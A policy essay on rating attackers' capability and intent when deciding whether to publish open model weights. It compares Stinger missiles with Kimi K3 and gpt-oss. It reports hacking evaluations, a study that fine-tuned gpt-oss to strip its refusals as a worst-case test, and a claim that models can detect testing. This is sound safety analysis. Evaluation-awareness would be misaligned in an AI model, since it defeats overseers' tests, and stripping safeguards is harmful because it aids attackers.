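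In October 2001, American forces were about to fly into Afghanistan to fight the Taliban, who still had about 100 Stinger missiles by American estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s* also reported that some of the missiles the Americans had recovered still worked when tested. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that buyers were offering $120,000 each and that more than 200 were still missing. But two editors at the military publisher Jane's told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the remaining missiles were probably too old to use.

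Old missiles can still be dangerous. In November 2002, terrorists fired two 24-year-old Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and narrowly missed. But this was the only such attack on an aircraft outside a conflict area by May 2004, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the office that audits the American government for Congress. The Afghan Stingers had therefore not caused the disaster that officials feared, at least outside war zones.

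The buy-back shows how hard it is to recover a capability, but it is a poor guide to how much harm follows. Buying back an open model's weights would also be less effective than buying back missiles, because sellers could keep a copy.

### Why an old release may stop mattering

A model seldom matters for ten years, which gives supporters of open weights a good answer to the ten-year figures. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and new ones keep coming out. Once a better open model is available, a state that turns hostile will download that one, and the old release will add almost nothing to the state's capabilities.

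If a better open model arrives after six months, the developer's rating has to cover only six months. The chance that at least one of the twenty actors turns hostile in that time is 18%, not 98%. The Canadian studies found that analysts make good forecasts over periods that short.

The Stinger had substitutes too, since by 1993 Britain, France and Russia made similar missiles and several other countries were developing or selling them. Buying back every Stinger would not have kept such weapons from terrorists. To judge how much the missing Stingers added, the relevant comparison is with the missiles a hostile buyer could actually get. GAO put the world's stock of shoulder-fired missiles at 500,000 to 750,000, so 200 missing Stingers were less than 0.05% of it, but governments held nearly all of that stock. According to Schroeder, American analysts tripled their estimate of the number on the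 black market to 6,000 in 2004, after looters emptied Iraqi depots, which implies an earlier estimate of about 2,000. The missing Stingers would have been about a tenth of that.

Defenders also adapt. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model is good at finding. American military pilots learned to protect themselves from Stingers by flying at night and using decoys and strobe lights. Airliners were much slower to get protection. The American government did not begin a two-year programme to adapt military defences for them until 2003, about 17 years after the first Stingers reached Afghanistan. Similarly, a hospital may run the same equipment for years, even though a web browser may get a security fix within days.

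### What keeps an old model useful

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for his purpose. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss in August 2025, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results support OpenAI's claim that the release added little. They also suggest that gpt-oss will remain nearly as useful for that kind of question when newer models appear, because scores have little room left to improve.

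Computers also get cheaper. Suppose the cost of running a given model halves every two years. After ten years it would cost about a thirtieth as much, and an attacker who once had to rent servers might run the model on a machine at home, leaving no records with a rental company.

People also keep changing old models. Özcan and colleagues found that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared within months of its release. Developers of other software can connect an old model to better tools, and users can train it further on a narrow task. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore argues that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow. It cites DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around its safeguards. It adds that some models can now detect testing, so even the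 release-day comparison may be too favourable.

The argument that old releases matter less over time also depends on other developers continuing to publish better ones. If they stopped, because of a new law or a change in business plans, the last strong open model would remain the best available, and its developer would have to use the ten-year figures again. If they continue, the objection to a moving baseline still applies, since the release becomes unimportant only because attackers have something better.

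The argument that a released model becomes less dangerous over time seems fairly strong for hacking, because software changes constantly. Each year an old model faces better-defended targets while its rivals improve. The argument is weaker for biology, because human bodies can't be updated like software and new vaccines take time. An old model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous disease might stay dangerous for decades. A later model of equal ability would reduce the first developer's share of the blame without making anyone safer.

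### What an intent rating can still decide

A developer shouldn't treat a rating of attackers' intent as one-time permission to publish a model's weights, unless it has good reason to think the model will stop mattering before the rating goes out of date. If a model is tolerable only while no capable actor is hostile, the developer needs to be able to withdraw it. A rating can still help the developer decide when to publish, who should get access first, and what to watch for afterwards.

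Analysts forecast best over short periods, so their forecasts suit decisions about when to release a model. If an agency learns that a gang is trying to break into water companies just as a developer is about to publish a model that would help the gang, a three-month delay could give the companies time to fix their weakest systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the effects of withholding weights and measures the delay separately for each actor. This is sensible, because a state with equally good models of its own loses no time, while a gang that relies on open models loses the full three months. Waiting is most useful when it would delay the people whose intent is worrying.

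A developer can also release a model in stages. OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest that November, after watching for misuse in between. It could not recall any version once published, but it could have stopped before releasing the most capable one. A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Its account records would show what people try to do with the model, which is better evidence of intent than a guess made in advance. A few months without detected misuse would be only mild reassurance, because a careful criminal who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them.

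Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. The Stinger's history is a discouraging precedent. Foreign governments that bought Stingers had to let American officials inspect them, and American rules required a full count almost every year. GAO found that the records were incomplete and unreliable. In one country, officials counted about 30% more missiles than the responsible US office had on record, and in another they counted the cases without opening them. Counting copies of a file would be harder still, because a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. It is therefore much safer to rely on judgements about intent for a hosted service than for released weights.

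After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still watch for altered copies, reports of misuse and signs that a dangerous group has become interested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends continuous monitoring for releases that exceed the best closed models, and new tests when preset conditions are met. Monitoring cannot bring the weights back, but a warning that extremists had started using a model for biology could lead companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, and the developer to keep its next model closed.

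## One open-weight release rated by each method

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, four days after the British and American AI institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking skills. That test makes K3 a convenient example for comparing the ways of rating attackers.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its licence lets people download, alter and run it themselves (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about fifty times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Few people could run it at home, but others could rent servers or pay somebody who hosts a copy.

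*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports K3's results on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used for its earlier comparison. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

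K3 did worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how much more help a criminal could get from a closed American model than from K3. The scores are also weak evidence about well-protected targets, because the simulated network had no live defenders and its builders had deliberately included a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way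 in, but they did not describe who that might be.

### Five attackers

Suppose five kinds of attacker might use K3 to do damage by breaking into computers. The details are invented, but the first four resemble attackers described earlier.

- A leading state's hacking agency has thousands of staff and access to its own country's best AI models.
- A weaker state has about a hundred experienced hackers and no leading AI company.
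- A ransomware group has ten members who extort companies.
- An apocalyptic group has sixty members, including ten experienced programmers, and $1 million.
- A lone extremist has little hacking skill and less than $1,000.

RAND's operational capacity (OC) levels follow almost directly from these descriptions. In the matrix, the capability rating is the same number as the OC level. Intent is rated on five levels, like NIST's, by how strongly the attacker wants to disrupt or destroy its victims' systems. NIST also rates targeting, which matters less here because K3 isn't aimed at any particular organisation. The last column is the product of the two ratings, as in Singer's formula.

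| Attacker | OC level | Capability | Intent | Capability × intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state agency | OC5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Weaker state | OC4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Ransomware group | OC3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Apocalyptic group | OC3 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Lone extremist | OC1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The leading state agency ranks first by OC level but fourth in the matrix, because it spies all the time but would rarely want to destroy anything outside a war. The apocalyptic group moves from joint third by OC level to first in the matrix. It has the same OC level as the ransomware group because both have about ten skilled people and similar budgets.

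The intent ratings are easy to dispute. The leading state may be planting software in foreign power stations in case of war. An analyst who counted that as a strong wish to disrupt would rate the state's intent at 4, which would double its score to 20, the highest in the table.

### Harm that the release adds

Expected harm is the number of attackers multiplied by how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In this example, Moonshot's release of K3 changes only the chance of success, though a real release might also tempt some people to try. The chance of success without K3 is the chance for attackers who already have older open models such as GLM-5.2.

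| Attackers | Number | Attempts each per year | Success without K3 | Success with K3 | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state agencies | 2 | 0.01 | 60% | 60% | $10 billion | $0 |
| Weaker states | 5 | 0.2 | 30% | 33% | $500 million | $15 million |
| Ransomware groups | 50 | 200 | 6% | 6.6% | $1 million | $60 million |
| Apocalyptic groups | 2 | 0.05 | 2% | 4% | $10 billion | $20 million |
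| Lone extremists | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% | $10 million | $1 million |

Every number in this table is an illustrative guess. The ransomware figures are close to SaferAI's estimates, but no similar estimates exist for the two kinds of extremist. The test scores don't give the chances of success either, because it isn't known how much more often a gang's attacks would succeed with a model that gets six steps further through a simulated network.

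With these guesses, K3 adds $96 million of expected harm a year. Ransomware groups account for almost two-thirds of it, even though the matrix puts them level with the weaker state and RAND puts them below it. The leading state comes last because it already has better models, so it causes $120 million of expected harm a year with or without K3. That harm is a good reason for power companies to defend against the state, but not for Moonshot to withhold the weights.

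The results differ partly because the matrix rates one attacker of each kind, while the total depends on how many there are. K3 adds $10 million of expected harm per apocalyptic group, $3 million per weaker state, and $1.2 million per ransomware group. Ranked by harm per attacker, these three are in much the same order as in the matrix. The ransomware groups come first in the total only because there are 50 of them, making 10,000 attempts a year.

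The matrix also does badly at showing what the release changes. Suppose K3 raised the lone extremist's capability from 1 to 2 but moved no one else up a level. His score would double from 5 to 10, and the other scores would stay the same. Yet lone extremists account for only about 1% of the added harm. The apocalyptic groups' chance of success doubles too, but from such a low starting point that an assessor would probably leave them at level 3.

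### Changing the guesses about intent

The estimated number of attempts depends on intent more than the other figures do, and it could well be ten times too high or too low. SaferAI's estimate of the number of ransomware groups alone ranged from 1 to 40, and ransomware groups are easier to count than people who want the world to end.

| Attackers | Added harm with a tenth of the attempts | As first estimated | With ten times the attempts |
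|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | $6 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| Apocalyptic groups | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Weaker states | $1.5 million | $15 million | $150 million |
| Lone extremists | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Leading state agencies | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $9.6 million | $96 million | $960 million |

If the attack rate changes for one kind of attacker at a time, ransomware groups lose first place only when apocalyptic groups or weaker states attack ten times as often, or when ransomware groups attack a tenth as often. Lone extremists stay fourth in all these cases. But if they attack ten times as often and everyone else attacks a tenth as often, they come first, with $10 million.

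Only the leading state agencies keep the same rank whatever the intent figures are, because an uplift of zero times any number of attempts is zero. This depends on the guess that K3 adds nothing to what they can do. If K3 raised their chance of success by one percentage point, perhaps by letting them work without a foreign developer watching, it would add $2 million a year and they would rank above the lone extremists.

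A tenfold change has no exact equivalent in the matrix, but changing intent by one level can disrupt the ranking in a similar way. Raising the weaker state's intent from 3 to 4 would increase its score to 16, putting it above the apocalyptic group. Lowering the apocalyptic group's intent from 5 to 4 would reduce its score to 12, level with the weaker state and the ransomware group. The OC ranking stays the same in every case because it leaves out intent.

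### Why the total matters more than the order

Once Moonshot had published K3, all five kinds of attacker could get it. The company couldn't give it to the weaker states and keep it from the apocalyptic groups, so knowing which of them was more dangerous would not have helped it decide what to do. Ranking attackers matters to a release decision only if it changes the estimate of total harm or shows whether any attacker crosses a limit the developer has set.

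Suppose a developer thinks K3's benefits are worth at least $1 billion a year, so it would publish the model if the added harm were less than that. All the totals in the last table are below $1 billion, so it could publish without settling the argument about intent. If its limit were $5 million, it would withhold the model whichever total was right. If its limit were $200 million, the decision would depend on the estimates of intent, which nobody can make confidently.

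The estimate also depends on how long the harm lasts. Moonshot published a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 100 days after K3. If that model made K3 irrelevant to attackers, K3 added about $26 million of harm in total, rather than $96 million every year. If no better open model had come out, the guesses about intent would have had to stay accurate for years. The objection to a moving baseline also applies to the $26 million estimate.

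A developer that went by capability alone might instead refuse to publish any model that gives serious help to attackers at a particular OC level. K3 probably fails this test if the limit covers OC1 or OC2, since it can carry out a long attack on a weak network with little direction. At a success rate of one in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 65%. K3 would pass if the limit were the ability to break into an up-to-date browser, because it did not gain control in any of the 41 tests of that ability. The developer can apply either limit without ranking attackers, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and one low enough to stop every beginner would also block the release of most useful models.

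### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for training models, data on harmful skills, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train it a good deal further. The budget would put the attacker in RAND's OC4, although the attacker might be one person rather than a team of 100.

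Wallace and colleagues then did what this attacker might do. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests until its refusal rate was close to zero. They also trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. The biology copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On the simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints.

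OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether attackers could train gpt-oss to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded from the tests that attackers could not reach that level. The answer to the second question was also no, because another open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests.

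The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look slightly more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. They also warned against relying on comparisons alone, since a series of small steps could make open models dangerous without any one release looking important.

OpenAI assumed a determined attacker, as is usual in security testing, and did not estimate how many people would want to misuse gpt-oss or how often they would try. Motive played only a small part, for example when Wallace and colleagues considered how much an attacker would mind getting caught. They calculated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-funded group might make that many attempts in private, but that the number would probably deter anyone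 trying to stay hidden on a real network.

OpenAI could reasonably leave intent out because it found almost no uplift. A model that doesn't improve anyone's chance of success adds no harm, however many attackers there are, as with the leading state agencies above. This reasoning gets weaker as the uplift grows, and OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. The reasoning works less well for K3, which was noticeably better at hacking than any earlier open model the two governments had tested. A developer in Moonshot's position would have had to decide how much that improvement mattered, which depends partly on how many people would use it.

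METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them. METR's assignment also did not include judging whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

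METR mentions one case that OpenAI's description of the attacker left out. A biology start-up with more money might retrain gpt-oss for ordinary research and publish the improved version. The start-up would mean no harm, so it would rate zero for intent, but an extremist could download the improved model. To estimate the harm from the original release, an analyst would have to consider what well-meaning people might add to the model as well as what attackers might do with it.

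### What the American government decided

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the American president on telecommunications policy, published a report on open weights that President Biden had asked for. It based its analysis on marginal risk, comparing the risks of open models with those of closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

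The NTIA discussed terrorists, criminals and hostile states, but it did not estimate how many of them would use open models or how often. It focused more on whether the models gave them anything new. That focus was sensible in 2024, when open models were much weaker, but it left open what evidence would be enough to change the advice. Zhang points out that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. The NTIA report is now mainly of historical interest, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and his administration has taken a different approach.

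Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a capability threshold. It directs officials to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

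The threshold doesn't depend on who might misuse the model. Intent matters in two other parts of the order. The government helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access, which requires judging whom to trust. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which addresses bad intentions after someone has acted on them. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer choose who gets access, but prosecution is still possible if the police can find the culprit and he is within reach of American courts.

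Rating attackers by capability alone means assuming the worst about their intent, which does little harm here. If the NSA rates a harmless model as dangerous, its developer may lose up to 30 days, and only if it has volunteered. The same assumption would do much more harm if a model over the threshold could never be published.

The threshold would not have applied to K3 anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials' framework for carrying out the order covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for K3. An unnamed source in the same article says it relies on companies wanting good relations with the American government, which China doesn't care about. Mitchell's *SCOOP*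 (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

Outsiders can't tell how officials chose the threshold or whether they considered attackers' intentions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the framework but kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of reviews. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

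By November, American officials were considering requiring companies to disclose publicly whether they used Chinese AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That might discourage an airline or a bank from using them, but it wouldn't deter a ransomware group, which wouldn't comply.

China's government has more power over Moonshot. On 16 October it published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. The list included AI models for the first time. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of anything on the draft list while officials decide on the final rules, though it isn't clear what counts as exporting a model. When the list was published, anyone had been able to download K3 for 81 days.
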